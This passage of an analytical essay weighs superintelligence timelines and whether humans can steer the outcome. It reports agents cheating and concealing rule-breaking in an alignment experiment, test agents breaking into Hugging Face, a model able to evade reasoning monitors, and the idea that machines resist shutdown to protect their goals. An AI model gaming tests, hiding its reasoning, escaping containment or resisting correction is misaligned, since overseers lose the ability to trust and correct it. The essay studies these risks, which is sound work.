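| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI | Probably 2027 |

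None of these is a forecast of superintelligence. The AI Impacts question comes closest in one respect, because it requires machines to outperform people at every task, but the margin can be slight. The tasks include physical work, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because "every task" is not the same as every intellectual task.

Explicit dates for superintelligence come mostly from individuals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Ajeya Cotra of METR has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among the people who worry most about AI, the consensus puts the extreme dangers a few years away, not a few months. In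 November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts said superintelligence may arrive as soon as the following year, a
 statement that even someone who gives that year a 5% chance can agree with.

### Why the headline dates mislead

The year 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's results looks like an even chance of AGI by 2050, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel puts AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance would have to reach 62.5%, which happens some years after 2050. (The sum is approximate, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have it for the other.)

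The superforecasters' conditional date, 2047, needs a similar correction. The AI Impacts question also assumes that science continues without major disruption. If there is a 20% chance of a war or ban that would delay the forecast milestone past 2042, a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042 falls to 40%.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than its conditions. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts doesn't know why. Perhaps people asked about occupations imagine particular jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, and think of what makes them hard to automate. Newspapers that report only 2042 leave out the much later date from the same survey.

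The forecast also depends on how the survey answers are combined. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will come in 2035 and another is certain of 2095. Averaging their answers gives a 50% chance of AGI by every year from 2035 to 2094, so any of those years could be reported as the date with an even chance, although neither researcher expects AGI between 2035 and 2095. Real answers are less extreme but still vary enormously. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 round, combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and finds a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

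Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few people at the leading companies, who tend to expect faster progress, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The company researchers have seen the newest models, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

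Still, the change in forecasts between surveys is a useful signal, because AI Impacts has kept nearly all its questions the same from round to round, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The forecast date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, contrary to the suggestion in Platt's complaint that AGI always seems the same distance away.

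The researchers' change of mind doesn't show that they are now right. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and people can overreact to an impressive product. But the researchers gave their latest answers before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, and might well give earlier dates today.

The AI Futures Project reacts to evidence much faster. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November everyone in the group thought that, unless people deliberately slowed development, the superhuman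 AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for the automated coder.

The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. The group reckoned that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the forecast could easily move back, because this large a change relied mainly on one report, the estimate is uncertain, and the group admits that it published quickly and may have made errors.

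### The trends behind the early dates

The best-known trend is METR's task horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least sixteen in March.

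METR can't say how far above sixteen hours the true figure is, because it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks. Going from sixteen hours to 2,000, about a working year, would take seven more doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, an AI would succeed at year-long tasks half the time by about the middle of 2028. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of one every seven months, it would take until the spring of 2030.

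Forecasters who rely on this trend know its weaknesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up human engineers. An engineer who works at 1.5 times her old speed has gained 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, she works at twice her old speed after six months, three times after a year and five times after eighteen months. The group extends this curve until AI can do the work with almost no help from the engineer. The method doesn't depend on METR's tasks, but it requires knowing how much faster engineers work with AI, which they judge poorly themselves.

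A more damaging criticism is that the tests don't resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of research task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam thinks this gap exists because testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most real work.

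Naam's evidence is also limited, since it covers four months and includes little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Staff may also give better models harder jobs, in which case the success rate on jobs of a given length would understate the improvement. But his data come much closer to what people want to predict. If AI can finish a day's work in a test but not in a real workplace, its performance in the workplace is better evidence about when it will replace a researcher.

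The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on more than one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose steadily, by about 14 points a year, between September 2024 and September 2026. This is evidence of fast progress, but no score on the index corresponds to AGI, so it can't show how much more progress AGI would require.

AI models are reaching the top of individual tests even faster. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version, after which Epoch declared the test saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that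 used features designed by OpenAI, so whether AI matches people on that test depends on the software used with the model.

### Why the trends say more about AGI than about superintelligence

All these measures are scaled to human performance. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to finish it, so it can't include problems that no person could solve. A test on which a model already scores near the maximum can't distinguish that model from a much better one. The trends can therefore show AI approaching the human level in more and more kinds of work, but they become uninformative at about the point where superintelligence would begin.

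These curves are incomplete evidence even for AGI, since they mostly cover work that someone can grade. They also don't predict when a fundamental breakthrough will come, and 52% of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need one. Another 26% thought only that current methods might be enough.

If better AI speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence could follow AGI within a few years, but the strength of this feedback is still very uncertain. Even without it, ordinary progress would probably take machines past the human level in time, since that level is not an obvious limit for them. If AGI arrives in 2035, developers would have 21 years to improve on it before 2056, nearly six times as long as the period from GPT-4 to today.

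Ordinary progress might slow down, however. Much of the recent improvement came from companies spending far more on chips each year, and they can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate for another thirty years. Training on human writing may also help less once a model has to do things no human has done. Even so, only a large slowdown would keep superintelligence from arriving within two decades after AGI.

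This is why "within decades" is much easier to defend than "within three years". The first requires AGI to arrive in the 2030s or 2040s and ordinary progress to continue for a while afterwards. The second requires current trends to hold on messy work, strong feedback and no delays.

The likelihood of superintelligence within decades depends largely on which evidence one trusts. The institute's panel gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of following within a decade, its chance of arriving by 2060 is about 20%, plus some more for cases where AGI arrives in the 2050s. Someone who trusts the trends more than the panel might put AGI by 2040 at 80%. If she also thinks there is a 75% chance that twenty more years of progress would be enough to reach superintelligence, she gets 60% by 2060. The evidence is good enough to make superintelligence within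 decades a serious possibility, but to call it likely, one has to believe that the panel is too cautious.

### What could change the odds by 2030

Results from ordinary work would be the most informative. If AI at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can complete four out of five month-long research projects without anyone tidying up the tasks first, Naam's objection will be much weaker. If such projects still fail while test scores keep rising, forecasters should stop using the scores to predict when AGI will arrive.

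Evidence about superintelligence would have to come from work that people can judge afterwards but can't do themselves. For example, an AI might repeatedly choose research directions that leading scientists had rejected and turn out to be right, or forecast events much better than the best human teams. Success in several unrelated fields would be much stronger evidence than another mathematics result, because chess programs have beaten people for decades without becoming good at anything else.

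Growth in spending on chips has to slow eventually, and how AI progress responds will also be informative. If AI keeps improving at the same rate, better ideas must be driving the progress, perhaps including ideas produced by AI. If progress slows in step with spending, the fast years since 2023 will be a poor guide to the 2030s.

When superintelligence doesn't arrive by a predicted date, people should lower their estimates by different amounts. Suppose one person gives it a 50% chance of coming by the end of 2030, a 30% chance of coming between then and 2056, and a 20% chance of coming later or never. If 2030 ends without it, their estimate of the chance that it comes by 2056 should fall from 80% to 60%. For someone who gave it only a 5% chance by 2030 and a 45% chance between then and 2056, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 47%, because they already thought it unlikely to come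 by 2030.

Both should lower their estimates less if governments or companies have deliberately slowed development in the meantime. The AI Futures Project and AI Impacts leave some kinds of interruption out of their forecasts, so if a treaty halted training in 2028, a missed date would be very little evidence of what developers could have built.

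## Whether deliberate action can make the outcome good

Singularitarians want people to act before superintelligence arrives, which makes sense only if acting would help. Steering, meaning deliberate action beforehand that changes the result, requires four things:

1. The possible outcomes differ greatly.
2. Some early choices have lasting effects.
3. People can tell which choices would help.
4. People who can tell are able to carry those choices out.

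Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The builders' good intentions would make no lasting difference if competition among machines would produce much the same world whoever built them. A government might know which training run to stop, but that knowledge would be useless if a company abroad would carry out the same run.

Vinge thought the outcomes ranged from human extinction to a golden age in which people become their own successors. But he doubted that anyone could call even the golden age good, because he thought the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". That frame assumes separate minds that stay roughly the same, and he expected minds that could merge, split and copy themselves. Someone who lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating herself, and eventually she might feel little kinship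 with the person she had been.

This makes it hard to rank the strange futures, but people can still rank extinction below most of them. Similarly, parents can't know whether their daughter would be happier as a doctor or a musician, but they still know to protect her from traffic.

### Steering what nobody can predict

If people must discard all their models at the singularity, as Vinge wrote, they seem to have no way of telling which choices would help. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as the program did.

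The main reply is that people can often predict a result without predicting the steps. An example on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, is a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you are confident enough of arriving to get into the car.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about chess more precisely. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You make the same predictions about both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue should worry you more, because it has probably found something you missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue should reassure you. You know that Deep Blue is choosing moves to win, and your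 probabilities leave that out.

This refutes the claim that nothing is predictable after superintelligence, but it helps with steering only under some conditions.

Predicting the outcome requires knowing the AI system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal, whereas developers train today's AI systems and then try to find out what their goals are.

The prediction also covers only what the goal covers. You can be sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing whether your queen will survive, because your queen matters to its goal only as a means to winning. If a superintelligence's goal leaves out something people value, they can't predict what will happen to it. King Midas got exactly what he wished for, but his wish didn't include still being able to eat. People value many things. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even a shopper weighs price,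 safety, beauty, reliability and much else, and couldn't say exactly how much each one counts.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a person's mind, it may inherit that person's motives. And even if nobody knows its final goal, it will probably pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this last idea instrumental convergence.

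Of these methods, instrumental convergence requires the least knowledge, but it mostly predicts trouble, since a machine that seeks resources for some unknown purpose may take the ones people need. Predicting a good outcome requires knowing much more about the machine's final goal, so people can have reason to worry about superintelligence long before they know that much.

### Intelligence without goodness

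Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could in principle have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. Deliberate steering would matter much less if, as Yudkowsky once believed, a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it.

Bostrom says "almost" because a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man might still be extremely good at planning,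 which is all Bostrom's definition requires.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that minds will come to agree about the world as they get better at predicting it, because there is only one world to predict. Getting better at reaching their goals gives them no such reason to agree on what those goals should be. For example, two excellent generals on opposite sides may form the same view of the terrain and use it to try to destroy each other.

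The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build, so it doesn't by itself show how likely disaster is.

### The moral realist's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes a machine with all our abilities and more, while the claim that it could have any goal assumes one that only finds means to a fixed end. A chess program is intelligent in the second sense but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A machine able to outwit humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, as humans do, and might give up a harmful one.

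Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. Suppose a machine whose only goal is more paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips while it considers this, so it would choose whichever option leads to more of them, which is nearly always keeping its goal. He allows for unusual exceptions, such as a stronger machine offering it a huge number of paperclips to change its goal.

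If there are moral truths, the machine might have a better standard. Häggström points out that this would also require that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gives the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the previous ones are true, should put the chance of all three at 12.5%. If she would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks there would be no risk if all three were true, she should lower it to 8.75%.

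*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about shared values, giving humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. But it observes that people can break moral laws but not physical ones. A machine might likewise recognise a moral truth and ignore it.

The true morality might not favour humans, either. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a machine that acted on this might replace people with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once considered a compromise in which the machine would use almost all of the reachable universe to produce pleasure but leave the Milky Way to people.

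Häggström's own objection to his argument may be better than his critics'. When a biologist asked why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, he answered that a machine able to do so never really had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, which would be impossible if there were a morality that motivated every intelligent mind.

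### Do today's models disprove the thesis?

A newer objection is based on how developers train language models. Heylighen argues that these models learn human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He adds that living things have a drive to survive because evolution eliminated those without one, whereas a language model gets its goals from its users and has no reason of its own to preserve itself or dominate anyone. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of ethical judgement built from science fiction, similarly suggests that general intelligence comes with common sense, which would make the paperclip disaster unlikely.

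These are good reasons to expect present models to understand what people mean. A modern chatbot asked to make paperclips correctly infers that the user doesn't want to be turned into paperclips. But a system can identify what people want without having it as a goal, just as a con man often understands his victim's wishes without sharing them.

Learning from human writing is also a kind of inheritance, which is Bostrom's second way of predicting a machine's goals. He warned that inherited motives might not survive copying or later enhancement. Developers do keep training language models after the models have learned from text, often by rewarding them for completing tasks. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and ambition, which a model could inherit.

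Heylighen's deeper argument against separating intelligence from values is that the world offers too many possibilities to examine one by one, so an intelligent system needs values to pick out what is relevant. This seems right, but the values needn't be human ones. A chess program ignores hopeless moves because they don't help it win, and it doesn't need to care about anyone to do so. A machine can also resist being turned off without an evolved drive, because a task it has to finish next week gives it a reason to be running then.

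The orthogonality thesis makes steering necessary because nobody can rely on intelligence to supply good goals. It also makes steering hard, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal will not correct it just by becoming more intelligent. By Bostrom's reasoning, the machine will usually try to keep its goal, since keeping it makes achieving it more likely. A good goal might last for the same reason, which is partly why early choices matter so much.

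The truth may lie between the thesis and its denial. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that, as machines reflect, their goals might settle into one of a limited number of end points. People would then not have to specify the goal exactly, but only start the machine close enough to a good end point. That would make steering easier, provided that somebody could find out which starting goals lead to good end points.

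### Can developers set an AI's aims?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could do some of the work of correcting AI. The researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the user wanted). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model on a single chip, and saw how the model scored on three to five tests. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them.

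Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results so that an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on easy tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on three tests and none on a fourth scored zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on the secret test and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

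Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the agents' best methods with the average human one. Claude's best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

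Anthropic then ran a test closer to its real work, giving the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan of using each generation of AI to align a more capable one, though both figures cover only the ten faults in the study.

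A monitoring program found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records, or 2.4%. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some made training data that imitated the tests, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded those cases, but they could not exclude any that the program missed. Anthropic thinks the program caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions.

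The study therefore shows that developers, or their AI systems, can greatly reduce faults they already know how to measure. But a model could behave well on every test for more than one reason, so the study doesn't establish its ultimate goal.

### Can developers check them?

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps, or have another AI read them, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

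When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. According to Fortune, Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

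OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety rules. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* asks what happens when a model becomes more capable and harder to monitor at the same time. One consequence is that good test results become harder to interpret. Suppose a company's monitors catch an old model breaking the rules 18 times in 1,000 tasks, and a new one nine times. If they catch 90% of violations by both, the new model is twice as well behaved. But if they catch 90% of the old model's violations and only 45% of the new one's, each model broke the rules 20 times and nothing has improved. OpenAI can partly avoid this problem by judging what Astra does instead of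 what it writes while thinking, but some bad intentions don't lead to a visible action until it is too late.

OpenAI did find one danger before it released Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach Critical, the company's highest category of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. But this evidence concerned Astra's capabilities, not its aims.

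OpenAI's checks had worked less well in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. Fortune reports that the company did not learn of the intrusion until a week later. OpenAI then paused training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and added more monitoring. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

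The incident is evidence both for and against the idea that steering can work. It shows that a leading company can stop valuable work when it is frightened enough, which Vinge's argument about competition gives little reason to expect. But a company can't respond to something it hasn't noticed, and a week is a long time if the escaped system thinks much faster than the people looking for it.

### From present models to superintelligence

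All this evidence comes from systems that people can still mostly supervise, so the successes may not carry over to a superintelligence.

People may no longer be able to judge the work. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had tests, partly because this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. On harder problems, an automated researcher could make a mistake or cheat, and a human reviewer might approve the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), which describes an earlier experiment, raises the question of what to do once models become smarter than the people supervising them. Having a weaker model supervise a stronger one may help, but in every test so far, humans could also check the stronger model.

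A superintelligence might also recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. It would get the same score as one that shared its developers' aims, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

Anthropic's researchers reported on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A test of one well-behaved model may therefore reveal little about what thousands of copies would do together.

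Later training could also undo the improvements. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on larger models, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

The failures might not carry over either. A more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions, and researchers may find ways to read a model's internal workings without relying on what it writes. Better AI also gives them more help. But relying on this means expecting the methods to improve before the systems become too dangerous to learn from, and the Astra results show that a change of design can make checking harder very quickly.

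### Does a tiny chance of success justify the effort?

Some people argue that steering is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because the stakes are so high. Suppose an engineer could save 50 lives over her career by making roads safer. If she worked on AI safety instead, she might raise humanity's chance of survival by one in ten million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 820 lives in expectation, so it seems she should change jobs.

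If her work would raise the chance by only one in a billion, it would save about eight lives, and she should stay with the roads. But if she also counts a trillion future people who will exist if humanity survives, the same increase is worth about 1,000 lives. If somebody persuades her that the increase is really one in a trillion, she can get back to 1,000 lives by imagining a quadrillion future people.

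The argument is suspicious because a large enough future makes up for any probability of success, however small, so no evidence against the plan could ever make her give it up. By the same reasoning, she should hand her savings to a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic if she thinks there is the slightest chance he is telling the truth. And nobody has the evidence to tell whether a plan has a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping or of doing harm.

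Häggström replies that the odds are not tiny. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10%, and says he does not make arguments like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

But his 10% estimate covers only the danger. The argument also requires an estimate of how much the work would reduce that danger, because a person can be certain that an asteroid is coming and have no way to deflect it.

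Suppose that 10,000 people working on safety could together lower a 10% risk to 9.9%. Each would reduce the risk by one in ten million on average, the figure the engineer began with. Together they would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, even though her own chance of making the difference is tiny. People vote and give blood for much the same reason. The argument doesn't require her to count future people, or to accept that a large enough reward justifies acting on any chance, however small.

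The more serious problem is that the work could do harm. Suppose there is a 55% chance that her work lowers the risk by one in ten million and a 45% chance that it raises it by as much. The expected benefit then falls from 820 lives to 82, which is still more than the 50 from working on roads. At 53% and 47%, it falls to 49, and she should keep working on roads. She therefore has to be only slightly better than chance at telling good interventions from bad ones.

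Deliberate attempts to make the outcome good can backfire. Yudkowsky spent years on an AI design that he later thought would have killed everyone, and the people who founded companies to make AI safe may have brought the danger closer. Detecting and containing failures seems much less likely to backfire. It's hard to see how the world would be worse off if OpenAI had found out about its agents' break-in on the first day instead of the eighth. The case for this kind of work is therefore stronger than the case for racing to build the first superintelligence, because the benefit of racing depends on many more guesses.

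### Who may steer

Even people who know how to steer a superintelligence may not have the right to do it on everyone's behalf. A company needs a permit to build a chemical plant, partly because an explosion would hurt the neighbours. A superintelligence that escaped control could harm everyone, and most people have never had a say in whether anyone should build one.

In 2026 AI companies still largely set their own pace. In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both decisions may have been right, since the companies had different models and safeguards. But each company had a great deal of money at stake when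 it judged the risk to other people.

The poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's statement suggests the public would choose more caution, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because respondents can agree with the statement without considering how long they would wait for a cure for their own illness or what powers they would give inspectors. A better survey would have people in many countries choose between specific risks and specific delays.

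Häggström's proposal to require the consent of a solid majority of humanity answers the democratic objection most directly. It would be extremely difficult to carry out, and it leaves open what a majority may do to a minority. If 70% of people voted to wait twenty years, some of the other 30% would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, so waiting also imposes a risk on people who didn't agree to it. Unlike a launch that went wrong, though, a delay could be ended by a later vote.

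National governments could decide instead, through licences or laws. That would give voters some influence, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would have to live with what Congress allowed. A treaty could represent many more people, though some of the governments that signed it would be unelected.

Outside evaluators and a common monitoring standard, like the one Kokotajlo wants, would make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own safety. But the public would still need a law or a binding agreement to stop a launch.

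Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine consult everyone's predicted wishes, but only after a few people had decided to turn it on. A more modest approach is to build systems that people can correct or stop, so that the first builders' choices aren't permanent. This is difficult if Bostrom is right that intelligent machines tend to protect their goals. Such a system would also obey whoever can correct it, which could be a company's board or a president. If developers learn to build one, the public will need some way to correct the people who control it.
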